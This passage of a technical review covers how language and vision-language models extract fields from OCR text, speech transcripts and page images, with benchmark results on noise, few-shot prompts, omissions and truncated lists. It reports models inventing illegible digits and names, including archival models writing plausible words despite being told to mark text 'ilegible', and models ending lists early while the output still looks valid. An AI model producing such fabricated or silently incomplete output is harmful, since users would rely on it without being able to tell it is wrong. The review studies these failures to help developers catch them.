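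Seven of the ten changes are on the forms, where Qwen2.5-7B leads on clean text and Mistral-7B usually leads on OCR text. On both sets of receipts, Qwen2.5-7B keeps first place in Exact Match and Value F1 with every engine, and all three changes are in Key Recall. Some of the margins are tiny. On the short receipts with EasyOCR, Qwen2.5-7B passes Gemma 7B by 0.9870 to 0.9856, or about two fields out of nearly 1,400. So although the leading model changed in 10 of 27 cases, a developer who extracts four fields from receipts would still have picked the right model from the clean-text ranking.

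Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, offer a mechanism that may explain why models respond differently to the same errors. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and a common word is often a single token. Changing one character forces the tokenizer to split the whole word again. For example, "shipment" might be one token, while "shiment" becomes several fragments that rarely occur together. They found that models of very different designs got worse at nearly the same rate when whole words were dropped, but diverged when characters were changed. OCR noise consists largely of character errors, so it is more likely to change a ranking of models than dropped words are.

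### Worked examples in the prompt

A common way to improve extraction is to put a few solved documents in the prompt. Anvari tested this with one, two and three examples on two of the models, and the results were uneven.

On PaddleOCR's text of the short receipts, LLaMA 3-8B's Exact Match rose from 0.3444 without examples to 0.6859 with two, higher than Qwen2.5-7B reached with any number of examples. Most of that gain probably came from learning the output format, not from handling OCR errors better. Without examples, the model also missed about a third of the keys on clean text, and a single example fixed this almost completely.

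Qwen2.5-7B had less to gain from the examples. Its Exact Match on the short receipts rose from 0.5742 to 0.6715 with three examples. On the itemised receipts, it peaked at 0.5090 with one example and fell to 0.4806 with two, just below its score of 0.4855 with none.

The choice of examples mattered as well as their number. Anvari drew 20 sets of three forms at random from groups of low, medium and high complexity, with some sets mixing the three, and tested them on the clean text of the forms. She measured complexity with eight features, such as the number of pairs and the length of the values. With simple examples, Qwen2.5-7B's Value F1 averaged 0.5146, below the 0.5519 it scored with no examples. Medium-complexity forms worked best, averaging 0.5785, but the five sets ranged from 0.5373 to 0.6176, so a developer who tried only one could conclude either that examples help or that they hurt.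 One set of complex forms was so long that it pushed part of the target document out of the prompt in all 47 cases.

All of these examples came from clean text, even when the target document came from OCR. They could show a model what the fields look like but not how to handle a damaged value. An example that maps "7/0z018" to null would test this more directly.

### What a larger model can recover

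The largest model in this benchmark has 8 billion parameters, and all five date from 2023 or 2024. Anvari leaves open whether much larger models would behave the same way, but argues that no model, however large, can restore evidence missing from the text.

That argument can be made exact. Let $t$ be the OCR text and $v$ the true value of a field. A model that sees only $t$ has to treat all pages that produce the same $t$ alike, so its accuracy on the field cannot exceed

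$$\sum_t P(t)\,\max_v P(v\mid t)$$

The upper limit on a model's accuracy is the score of a perfect reader who always picks the most probable value. For "CONDTTION OF SHIMENT", the best guess is almost certainly right, because hardly any other phrase could have produced it. If an engine reads both 1 and 7 as "1", and the last digit of an invoice number is equally likely to be either, the best guess is right half the time. A larger model can get closer to the limit but cannot pass it, so it should help a lot with damaged words but very little with damaged digits, unless something else on the page, such as a total, shows what they were.

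*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that, at a typo rate of 10%, the small model in Google's Gemma family lost 9.9% of its score and the large one lost 3.7%. Language models also tend to handle errors better than the kinds of model they are replacing. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026), a study of event detection in Bangla, found them less sensitive to spelling and speech-recognition errors than smaller models of an older design. In *Key Coverage Matters* (2026), the conventional extractor's F1 score on clinical reports fell from 0.906 to 0.632 when the researchers corrupted 2.5% of the characters.

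On business documents, Shen and colleagues found that a larger model helped most when the input was only OCR text. Within the Gemini family, the mean F1 rose from 57% for the smallest model to 74% for the largest. None of the eleven models they tested did better than about 74% from OCR text alone. The study had no clean text for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error is due to OCR.

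Lost layout is harder to make up for. *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* describes a test on 100 academic transcripts from applicants to a German master's programme. Six OCR engines supplied the text, and versions of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters extracted the courses. A course counted as correct only if its subject area, name, grade and credits all matched. The table gives the F1 scores for three of the five sizes.

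| OCR engine | 4B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU | 0.427 | 0.501 | 0.509 |
| PP-OCRv5 | 0.170 | 0.169 | 0.324 |
| docTR | 0.201 | 0.209 | 0.311 |
| PP-StructureV3 | 0.129 | 0.157 | 0.179 |
| Pytesseract | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.151 |
| EasyOCR | 0.080 | 0.108 | 0.112 |

The 4B model did better with MinerU's text than a model almost 60 times its size did with any other engine's text. The researchers attribute this to MinerU's layout, which keeps text from the same printed row together and marks the cells of each table. Layout is probably a large part of the reason, but PP-StructureV3 also marks tables and came fourth, so the marks presumably have to be in the right places.

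The choice of engine matters much less when the alternative is good enough. In *The American Medical Directory Panel* (Dahl, Li and colleagues, 2026), replacing a commercial engine with an open-source one lowered a large DeepSeek model's recall by only 2.3 to 2.4 points.

### Speech transcripts

Speech recognition causes the same problem, and there are results for much stronger models. In *FormBharo*, Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (2026) built a voice agent that fills in an enrolment form over the phone for a maternal health programme in India. They tested eleven language models on 960 simulated calls in Hindi, using recordings of five speakers, some with background noise, a distant microphone or unusually fast or slow speech. Each model extracted the answers from perfect transcripts and from the output of three speech recognisers.

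The strongest models lost little accuracy when measured one answer at a time. GPT-5.5 fell from 99.8% to 95.2% with the recogniser that hurt it most, and none of the top four lost more than that. (GPT-5.5 ranked first on perfect transcripts but not with any recogniser, so rankings change among large models too.) But the share of fields correct at the end of a call fell much further, by a median of 7 to 14 points depending on the recogniser. Dalmia and colleagues attribute this to uncorrected errors accumulating over a call. The form also branches, so a wrong answer to one question can determine which questions come next.

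The scores for completed forms are good evidence that the transcript limits how many fields a model can get right. On perfect transcripts, the eleven models got between 92.8% and 100% of the fields right. On transcripts from Nova-3, the weakest of the three recognisers in this test, they scored between 83.4% and 87.1%, with Claude Opus 4.8 within two points of the much cheaper GPT-5.4-mini. If stronger models could work out what the caller had said, the gap between strong and weak models should have widened on bad transcripts, but it narrowed. The one large exception was GLM-5.1, which dropped from 99.6% to 58.7% on another recogniser's transcripts while most of the others stayed around 90%, so a capable model can still do far worse than the transcript allows.

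Ordinary software rules corrected some errors that were not caused by mishearing. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes returned a number as text, which counted as an error when answers were scored individually, but the agent's software converted the text to a number and the completed forms were entirely correct. A rule that a phone number must have ten digits cannot correct a misheard digit.

Nova-3 also had the lowest word error rate of the five recognisers that Dalmia and colleagues compared. That rate counts harmless spelling variants as errors, and Nova-3 dropped to fourth when the researchers excluded those variants. As with the OCR engines, a general error rate is a poor guide to how many fields will be right.

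Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, reached a similar conclusion about size with older models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They added noise to spoken questions, transcribed them, and asked each model to answer from a clean passage. With moderate noise, the models kept 96 to 97% of their original F1 score. With the heaviest noise, when about half the characters were wrong, they kept 63 to 71%, and a 10.7B model kept the most. A single wrong character could change the question. In one case, "the Qing dynasty" became "the first dynasty".

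Losing a short word can reverse a value. In *Beyond WER* (2026), a stress test of software that writes clinical notes, a patient says "I don't see that larger circular rash", the recogniser drops the "don't", and the note records a rash. The altered sentence is still fluent, so little in it signals an error to the model. In terms of the limit above, the most probable reading of the transcript is wrong.

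### Warnings, repairs and direct input

Warning a model that its input may contain recognition errors doesn't necessarily help. Jung and Choi added a note that the question came from speech recognition and might contain errors, and asked the model to infer what the speaker had meant. The note made almost no difference to the two 32B models and lowered the F1 of the 10.7B model by nearly 4 points. For extraction, this instruction might do harm, because it encourages the kind of repair that produced 7/02/2018. These results don't show whether an instruction to return null for damaged values would help.

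A language model can also correct the text before extraction. In the *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026), the best systems made large improvements without seeing the page, mostly where the OCR was poor. Unnecessary edits could make good OCR worse. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* likewise found that correction had no consistent benefit and often damaged accurate text. The correcting model has the same limit as the extracting one, and its output no longer shows which characters were doubtful.

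The remaining option is to give the model the original recording or page image. Jung and Choi compared a 7B model that takes audio directly with a pipeline that transcribes the recording and passes the text to a closely matched 7B model. The audio model's F1 was higher at every noise level, by 4 points on clean speech and by 11 with the heaviest noise, because it had information that the transcript had lost. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a transcript turned the command "Heat down" into "Feet down" and led a text model to the wrong action. A model given the audio often recovered the meaning of such commands, but it also made its own errors, in one case replacing "rap" with "rock". Models that read page images make comparable substitutions, and in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) larger models were not consistently less prone to them.

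## Guessing at text that cannot be read

A vision-language model that reads the page image doesn't inherit errors from separate OCR software, but it can introduce two kinds of its own. It can guess at illegible characters. On the clinic's referral form, for example, it may make up the two smudged digits of the patient's phone number. It can also replace characters that are clearly visible but improbable, so a model may return "Johnson" when the surname on the form is "Jonson".

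The two failures need different fixes. No model can recover digits covered by a smudge, so the model should mark them as unreadable. The surname is legible, so the model only has to copy it.

### How expectations compete with the image

A language model learns from its training text which characters and words usually occur together. When it transcribes a page, it combines those expectations with the evidence in the image. Bayes' rule gives an idealised version of the trade-off:

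$$P(\text{text}\mid\text{image})\propto P(\text{image}\mid\text{text})\,P(\text{text})$$

The factor $P(\text{image}\mid\text{text})$ is how well the image fits a reading, and $P(\text{text})$ is how common that reading is. If a stain hides a word completely, every reading fits the image equally well and the most common one wins. If the word is legible, the image should decide, but a large enough difference in $P(\text{text})$ can still outweigh it. Suppose "problem" is 10,000 times as common as "prbolem". The image then has to favour "prbolem" by more than 10,000 to 1 before it becomes the better answer. (A real model doesn't calculate the two factors separately, so this describes the trade-off and not what happens inside the model.)

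A model's expectations about language often help it read damaged text. If a stamp covers one letter of "allerg_es", almost nothing but an "i" fits. Some models rely heavily on these expectations. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses page images, on pages with random letters in place of words. In the model's Tiny mode, precision fell below 20%.

A model should fill a gap only when the rest of the page determines the answer. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tests models on scientific figures with both kinds of gap. It blurs some labels that a model could still work out, for example by matching colours in a chart's legend, and others that nothing else in the figure reveals.

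### Characters that are gone

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced KIE-HVQA, a benchmark that measures how models handle missing characters. Its 400 test items are based on identity cards, invoices, prescriptions and similar documents. The researchers blurred or covered parts of the answers and labelled each character as clear, partly hidden but recognisable, or unrecognisable. To set the labels, they cropped out each damaged character and asked GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B whether it was visible. Human experts settled the disagreements.

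A model should copy the clear characters, copy the partly hidden ones but mark them as uncertain, and leave a gap for the rest. On one food label, the carbohydrate value is a 5, a hidden digit and then ".1g". An older Qwen model returned "54.1g", with a 4 in place of the hidden digit. On the referral form, a model following this rule would copy the nine legible digits of the phone number and mark two as missing.

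He and colleagues also trained a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to follow the rule. They first fine-tuned it on worked examples. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is a weighted sum of three similarity scores, one for the clear characters, one for the unclear characters and one for the final answer. Each compares an output $y$ with the key $k$:

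$$s(y,k)=1-\frac{d(y,k)}{\max(|y|,|k|)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of single-character edits that separate the two, and the bars denote length. The key contains a space wherever a character is unrecognisable. For the carbohydrate value, an output that leaves the space scores 1 on the final answer, while "54.1g" has one wrong character in five and scores 0.8. Any other digit would also score 0.8, even the one originally on the label, whereas an ordinary answer key would give a higher score for guessing that digit.

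The trained model averaged 58.05 on the benchmark, compared with 30.21 for GPT-4o and 35.03 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the other models. Its lead of about 28 points over GPT-4o is not a clean measure of how much less it invents, because the lead was larger on clear characters, where there is nothing to guess (33 points), than on unclear ones (25 points). GPT-4o scored only 22.78 on the clear characters. It reads clear print well on other tests, so it probably lost many of these points because it had no practice in sorting characters by visibility.

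Most of the improvement also came before reinforcement learning, since the fine-tuned model already averaged 52.20. The untrained model's score is uncertain, however, because the paper lists identical results for the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5-VL. With all three parts, the reward raised the score on unclear characters from 57.25 to 61.34. When the reward covered only clear characters, that score was 44.15, lower than with fine-tuning alone. Scores on three standard reading tests barely changed, so becoming more cautious did not make the model worse at ordinary reading.

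Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, tested the same failure on a larger scale. Their benchmark, DocHallu, has 2,671 pairs of images, each an original document and a damaged copy. Evaluators can use the pairs to check whether a model that reads a value correctly from the original still returns one when the evidence is gone. Every model they tested invented content, and did so more often for numbers, where errors are hardest to notice, than for text.

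Hwang and colleagues traced the errors with activation patching, a technique that copies a model's internal values from one run into another to find which part of the model changes the output. Invented content was strongly associated with errors in the vision encoder, which turns the image into numbers for the language model, and the text-writing stage could then amplify those errors. Filtering the outputs with another language model reduced users' exposure to invented content by 36% on average and by 88% at best.

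Newer models are better at recognising unreadable text, at least when asked. The table in *Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026) shows how often models identified a problem with the image, with and without a prompt to help them.

| Model | Degraded image, unprompted | Degraded image, prompted | Hidden target, unprompted | Hidden target, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 79.0% | 9.5% | 53.5% |
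| GPT-5 | 36.5% | 89.5% | 4.5% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.5% | 92.0% | 9.0% | 49.5% |

An extraction prompt that lists the fields without mentioning legibility is closer to the unprompted case. Even in the prompted case, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed about half of the hidden targets.

*Know When to Zoom* (2026) reports more encouraging results from November for seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models were shown printed codes at less than half the size that each could read, and they rarely claimed to have read one. Sonnet and Sol gave highly confident answers 98% of the time, and in every one of those answers they said the code was unreadable.

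This suggests that the invention rates of the 2025 models overstate the problem today. But this test required the models to judge whether the code was readable, which an ordinary schema doesn't. A tiny code is also harder to guess from language patterns than a familiar word or a date with one digit missing.

### Characters that are visible but improbable

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, a study by Amazon researchers from July 2026, measures how often models override legible text. Its benchmark, FaithC4, has 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. The researchers altered about 5% of the characters on each page by either shuffling the letters inside words ("standard" became "sdanartd"), swapping letters for similar-looking ones ("stsndord") or replacing them at random ("xkpmewqi"). They then rendered the pages sharply and used the altered text as the answer key, so a system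 that copies the page exactly gets full marks.

They tested 15 systems. On scrambled English words, traditional OCR software and Gemini 3 Flash never restored the original spelling. At the other extreme, olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised in reading documents, restored it in 58.63% of its errors on these words. The paper sometimes describes such figures as shares of all the altered words, which makes the problem look far bigger than it is. olmOCR got 4.81% of the scrambled words wrong, so it restored about 2.8% of them (58.63% of 4.81%). The fourth column below shows this share for other systems.

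| System | Scrambled words wrong | Rewrites as a share of those errors | Scrambled words rewritten | All words wrong, clean page | Untouched words wrong, scrambled page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% | 0% | 0.40% | 0.57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% | 0.35% | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.8% | 0.73% | 2.45% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.33% | 1.2% | 0.40% | 2.93% |
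| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% | 0.42% | 3.76% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% | 1.34% | 7.89% |

The last two columns may matter more for extraction than the rewriting itself, because scrambling a few words also made the models misread unchanged words. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on unchanged words was 7.3 times its rate on clean pages, and olmOCR's was about nine times. An average English page has 599 words, of which about 44 are scrambled. At these rates, Qwen3-VL-4B misreads about 2 of the scrambled words and about 16 of the others. Several misspellings on a form could therefore cause errors in fields that are spelled correctly.

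Errors tend to spread more to untouched words in models that rewrite more. The researchers suspect a common cause but did not test for one. Scores on clean pages don't predict this spread. Qwen3.5-4B and Gemini 3 Flash have the same error rate on clean pages (0.35%), but on scrambled pages Qwen gets 2.18% of the untouched words wrong, compared with 0.41% for Gemini.

The researchers attribute rewriting to strong language expectations, because traditional OCR, which has almost none, was affected least and general-purpose models were usually affected most. Gemini 3 Flash doesn't fit that explanation very well, since it is a capable general-purpose model but copied as faithfully as the traditional engines. Strong expectations probably make rewriting possible, while training determines how far those expectations override the image.

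To test when rewriting happens, the researchers highlighted one word per page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model rewrote 7.6% to 10.0% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3.2% of those with seven and none of those with eight or more. Scrambling changes the model's internal representation of a long word more than that of a short one, so less resemblance to the original remains. Of the 20 rewrites, 19 were in the quarter of words whose representation had changed least. The model never restored a word made of random letters, which resembles no real word. With only 20 cases, the cutoff at eight letters is uncertain, but short values, including many surnames, seem to be most at risk.

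The rest of the image can also affect how a model reads a word. *When VLMs Trust Context* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 15 models on 781 generated pictures of signs, labels and packaging, each with a misspelled word in a scene that suggests the correct one, such as "dolphiin" beside a dolphin. Every model rewrote some of the misspellings, from 8.45% of all the misspelled words for the most faithful Gemini model to 58.51% for InternVL3-38B. Gemini 3 Flash, which rewrote nothing in FaithC4, rewrote 11%. The rates are high partly because the researchers designed every picture so that the text and the scene conflict, so they don't estimate how often this happens on ordinary documents.

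Models rewrote the word more often when it was blurred, as Bayes' rule would predict. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 19% to 40%. When Cheng and colleagues used grey to cover everything except the word, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 12.2% to 2.6% and its share of exact copies rose from 85% to 97%. Cropping the image to the word worked about as well for the four models they tried. This is an easy precaution for a critical field if the software already has the field's location.

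Reasoning before answering didn't prevent rewriting. In the two smaller sizes of Qwen3-VL, the share of words rewritten was 17 to 18 percentage points higher in the versions that reason first than in those that answer directly. In one case, the reasoning contained the printed word "uher", then expressed doubt about it and ended with "usher". The largest size showed no such difference.

Training can make a model copy more faithfully. In *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues rewarded small models both for overall similarity to the page and for the share of altered words they kept. They used CHAOS-Bench, which changes one character in two or three words per page and counts how many of the changed words survive in the output (*MonkeyOCRv2*, 2026). Training raised the share that survived from 4% to 60% for Qwen3.5-2B. The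 model's score on ordinary document reading also rose from 80 to 91, so some of the gain probably came from reading pages better in general.

### Invented names behind a low error rate

A character error rate gives every character the same weight, so a model can have an excellent score and still name the wrong person. On a page of 2,000 characters, turning the surname "Pereira" into "Ferreira" takes two edits and adds 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, about as much as two missing commas.

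*When Low CER is Not Enough* found cases like this in an archive that historians and human rights investigators rely on, and where names matter a great deal. The 175 page images come from microfilm of documents produced mainly during Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode had the lowest median error rate, 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for docTR, the best traditional engine. But Qwen's mean was 11.17%, slightly worse than docTR's 10.23%, because on a few pages it skipped large parts of the text or repeated itself endlessly.

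Those breakdowns raise the mean, but other errors hardly affect either figure. The researchers found extra names in lists of people, even where the print was clear. They also found models replacing one person or country with another, mostly where the original was legible, and the resulting sentences still read naturally.

Most of the models wrote plausible words for areas with no recoverable text, although the prompt told them not to invent missing text and to write "ilegible" where they could not read it. Different models produced different words for the same area, which is good evidence that they guessed the words rather than reading them from faint traces on the page. The researchers give examples but no counts, so the frequency of these errors is unknown. They tested only models that run locally, which leaves out the strongest commercial ones.

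*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compares five open vision-language models with two traditional engines, Kraken and Tesseract, on printed editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic texts. On the Greek scans, Kraken and the vision-language model LightOnOCR-1B had the same median character error rate, 4.1%. When the researchers rendered pages with altered characters, Kraken's error rate rose by 2.8 percentage points and LightOnOCR's by 12.6, so two systems with equal scores on real pages can respond very differently to unusual text. In both languages, the error rate of every vision-language model rose more than that of either traditional engine.

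Changing the word order had little effect on any system. At least in these texts, the systems seem to rely more on expectations about which letters form a word than about which words form a sentence. This is a problem for codes and foreign names, which have unusual letter sequences.

An evaluator can't tell from a fluent error alone how much the model used the image of the page. Karamolegkou and colleagues compared the predictions for each token with and without the image. The image contributed less when olmOCR replaced one Greek word with another than when it confused similar letters. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image contributed more to the word replacements than to the letter confusions.

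This may be why general fixes are unreliable. One version of contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that the image makes more probable, lowered the error rates of two Qwen models by 1.1 and 1.7 points in Greek but raised them by 7.8 and 2.9 points in Arabic. Another version helped in Arabic but made no significant difference in Greek. A developer has to test such a fix on the documents in question. An average error rate is not enough for this, and checking a sample of names and numbers against the page would reveal more.

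### When silent correction helps

However, people often want errors corrected. If a referral gives the reason as "caugh 6 wks", the clinic is better off with "cough", because a search will find it. *State-Conditioned Visual Evidence Retrieval for Fine-Grained Perception in Document Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether a text reader should correct misspellings or reproduce them.

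For extraction, the answer depends on the field. Let $d$ be the share of values with damaged characters and $g$ the share of those that a model's expectations restore correctly. Let $u$ be the share of values that are right but look like misspellings of something more common, and $r$ the share of those that the model rewrites. If all errors cost the same, relying on expectations reduces the total only when

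$$dg>ur$$

In a free-text field such as the reason for referral, $g$ is high because context usually identifies a damaged word. Few correct words look like mistakes, so $u$ is low, and correcting a real misspelling does no harm. The same applies to fields with a short list of possible values, such as a country or a unit. The Uruguayan results suggest that the benefit can be large, since the best vision-language model's median error rate was less than a third of docTR's. (Better image processing probably accounts for some of that difference.)

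Three types of field come out the other way:

- Names. Many correct surnames are one letter away from a more common one, so $u$ is high. A clinic that files Ms Jonson under "Johnson" may open another patient's record.
- Amounts. Language expectations say little about whether a price is 41.50 or 47.50, so $g$ is low. A total that has to match its line items is an exception, but then the evidence is arithmetic and the software can check it separately.
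- Identifiers. A policy or part number has no correct spelling apart from what is printed, so $g$ is close to zero unless the code contains a check digit. One changed character either matches nothing in the database or matches somebody else.

Historical and legal records are a special case because a misspelling may be evidence. An archivist may want "caugh" kept exactly as the doctor wrote it.

The objection is also weaker than it looks because a system can copy the value as printed and put a corrected version in a second field. If the correction turns out to be wrong, the original is still in the output, whereas a model that corrects while reading doesn't record it.

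This only works if the model copies faithfully when told to, and instructions help only partly. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* tested a prompt that warned of possible typos and told the model to transcribe everything exactly. The instruction cut the extra errors caused by scrambling from 2.04 to 1.07 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 1.48 to 1.04 for Qwen3.5-4B. It also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%, so it could do more harm than good on a page of ordinary prose. For a policy number, it makes more sense to apply the instruction to a crop of that field alone, though none of these studies tested cropping and the instruction together.

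## Leaving out values that are there

An omission occurs when a model leaves a field empty even though the document contains the value, such as returning null for a doctor's name that is stamped on a clinic's referral form. A reviewer can distinguish an omission from a correct blank only by checking the original document.

Omissions are easy to underestimate. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites three human audits of AI-written clinical notes, in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. It also found that a second language model, asked to check a note against the transcript, was close to chance at noticing omissions, which, unlike false values, leave no text in the note to look up.

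Whether a null is an omission also depends on what counts as the document. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) had models extract 30 facts about machine-learning datasets from the papers that introduce them. Their answer key has null for anything the paper doesn't state, even if the dataset's web page does. A system that looks up the licence online may therefore lose a point for fabrication even if the value it returns is true.

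### A smudged but probable value

Suppose a smudge covers one digit of a phone number, and the remaining ink makes it about 95% likely that the digit is a 7. If the model returns null for the number, that could be an omission or a justified refusal to guess.

The prompt may determine whether null is the right answer for a partly legible value. If it asks for null unless every character is legible, null is correct, and a guess is an error even if it turns out to be right. If it asks for the most probable reading, null is an omission. Many prompts don't cover partly legible values. The prompt Zhang and colleagues used for LlamaIndex's ExtractBench asks for null when a field is not present in the document. Read literally, that makes null wrong for a partly legible number, because somebody clearly wrote a number there.

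If the instruction doesn't cover this case, the right output depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a wrong number is ten times as bad as a blank, the guessing threshold described earlier is 90%, and the system should return the 7. If the clinic texts test results to that number, a mistake might be 50 times as bad, which raises the threshold to 98%, and the system should return null. The page doesn't show how bad a mistake would be, so the developer has to put the rule in the prompt or the field's description.

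### Values that the model never finds

The simplest cause of an omission is that the model overlooks the passage with the answer. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) measured how the wording of a passage affects this. Its model searched clinical texts for every passage that records a medical decision and found 48% of them.

| Type of passage | Share found |
|---|---|
| Fewest function words ("the", "of", "was") | 58% |
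| Most function words | 24% |
| Most proper nouns | 61% |
| Fewest proper nouns | 43% |
| With hedging | 37% |
| Without hedging | 48% |
| With negation | 40% |
| Without negation | 49% |

A model is more likely to miss an allergy written as "she thinks she may have had some sort of reaction to penicillin as a child" than one written as "Allergies: penicillin". People could also disagree about whether the hedged sentence answers the field at all.

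The low recall is partly due to strict scoring. Overall recall rose from 48% to 71% when a passage only had to overlap the expected one by at least half, so the model had found many of the "missing" passages but drawn their boundaries differently. Wordy passages have more places where a boundary could fall, which may explain some of their low score.

Document length seems to matter less than one might expect, as long as the output is short. Arda and colleagues found essentially no correlation (−0.01) between Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on a paper and the paper's page count, which ranged from 6 to 119. In Contextual AI's ExtractBench, Ferguson and colleagues tested six models from 2025 on credit agreements that averaged 137 pages, using a 13-field schema. The four models that could accept files of that length got 81 to 87% of the fields right, their best results on any type of document.

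### Lists that stop early

Models have far more trouble with long documents when the output also has to be long. The table shows results from LlamaIndex's ExtractBench, which Zhang and colleagues ran in June and July 2026. The first three columns are F1 scores by document length, and the last two are precision and recall on the longest documents. All figures are percentages.

| System | Up to 10 pages | 11–50 pages | Over 50 pages | Precision, over 50 | Recall, over 50 |
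|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9 | 69.8 | 27.9 | 83.7 | 26.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 77.4 | 76.4 | 35.8 | 71.2 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 93.1 | 84.8 | 26.8 | 51.0 | 25.7 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 95.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 | 94.0 | 78.6 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | 90.1 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 89.4 | 87.5 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 94.2 | 80.5 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.1 |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.5 |

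The top three systems write the whole output in a single call. Codex and Claude Code are coding agents, which can open the file, write and run programs, and revise the result. The last two are commercial extraction services.

Gemini's F1 falls by 60 points between the shortest and longest documents, mainly because it drops whole records. The values it does return are mostly right. A document scores zero if the system returns nothing, so with a mean precision of 83.7%, Gemini can have returned nothing for at most three of the 20 long documents. For the others, it returned a list that was too short. Qwen's lower precision suggests that it also returned nothing for many of the long documents.

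A model can easily shorten a list because JSON lets it write a closing bracket after any complete record. The output is valid whether it contains 300 holdings or all 3,063. Constrained decoding doesn't prevent shortened lists unless the schema sets a minimum length. Telling Gemini to list every visible row didn't prevent them either.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the truncation to context limits, the amount of text a model can handle in one pass. A limit on output length also puts a ceiling on recall. If a model can write at most $M$ tokens and each of $N$ records takes $t$ tokens, then

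$$\text{recall}\le\min\left(1,\frac{M}{tN}\right)$$

The longest list in the benchmark has 26,725 rows. At 20 tokens a row, a model limited to 64,000 tokens could return at most 12% of it. But a model that hits such a limit usually stops mid-record and leaves broken JSON, so Gemini's high precision suggests that it often ended the list before reaching the limit.

On the 12 documents with tables of more than a thousand rows, all the single-call models scored below 10%, and Gemini scored 1.5%. Claude Code scored 87.8%. It can write a short program to copy the rows instead of writing out each one, an approach recommended in the prompt for large regular tables.

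LlamaIndex's own product ranks first, but the finding about long lists doesn't depend on it, because a competitor, Reducto, scores within 2.4 points of it on long documents and within a point on the very large tables. A bigger concern is that the benchmark has only 20 long documents, and three of them are degraded copies of other documents in it. Gemini also ran with a low reasoning setting.

Contextual AI's earlier benchmark also suggests that output length is a factor. Its research papers average 42 pages and their schema has only 16 fields, but their citation lists bring the expected output to about 25,000 tokens. GPT-5 produced no valid output for any of the six papers, but did for all ten of the much longer credit agreements, which need about 900 tokens each. Models returned nothing in 41 of the benchmark's 210 attempts, and GPT-5 accounted for 22 of these. An empty response loses every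 field, but a parser detects it immediately, while it accepts a shortened list as valid.

Ferguson and colleagues also reported that none of their six models could produce valid output for a schema of 369 fields, but that result is out of date. In LlamaIndex's benchmark a few months later, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6 returned output for every document with a very large schema, including tax returns with more than 1,300 fields. They scored 90.3% and 87.8% on these documents.

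### Work divided between several steps

One way to handle long or complicated tasks is to divide them among several model calls. Arda and colleagues compared this with a single pass on 88 papers. The third column of the table gives the share of fields that the paper documents but the system left empty, for 20 mostly descriptive fields such as how the data was collected and who annotated it. The last column gives the overall score with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a scale from 0 to 1.

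| Design | How it works | Documented fields left empty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | One call reads the whole paper and fills all 30 fields | 2.4% | 0.709 |
| Parallel Specialists | Five calls read the whole paper, and each fills one group of fields | 10.9% | 0.647 |
| Locator-Extractor | Each call sees only the passages selected for its group of fields | 12.9% | 0.566 |
| ReAct | An agent decides which tools to use and when to stop | 13.4% | 0.652 |
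| Triage + Critique | One call fills all fields, with planning before it and checks after it | 14.8% | 0.624 |

The single pass also scored higher than all four agent designs with GPT-5.4 and with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent designs cost 1.2 to 7.8 times as much per paper as a single pass on the same model.

To find out why, the researchers examined 117 fields on which an agent design had scored below the single pass. The agent had left 51 of them empty even though the information was documented. ReAct left 15 empty, and for 8 of those the information appeared elsewhere in the output, either under another field or in the agent's explanation for the blank. For example, in the paper on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, crowdworkers marked 2.6% of the questions as unanswerable. The agent reported this figure under annotation analysis but left the field for missing data empty.

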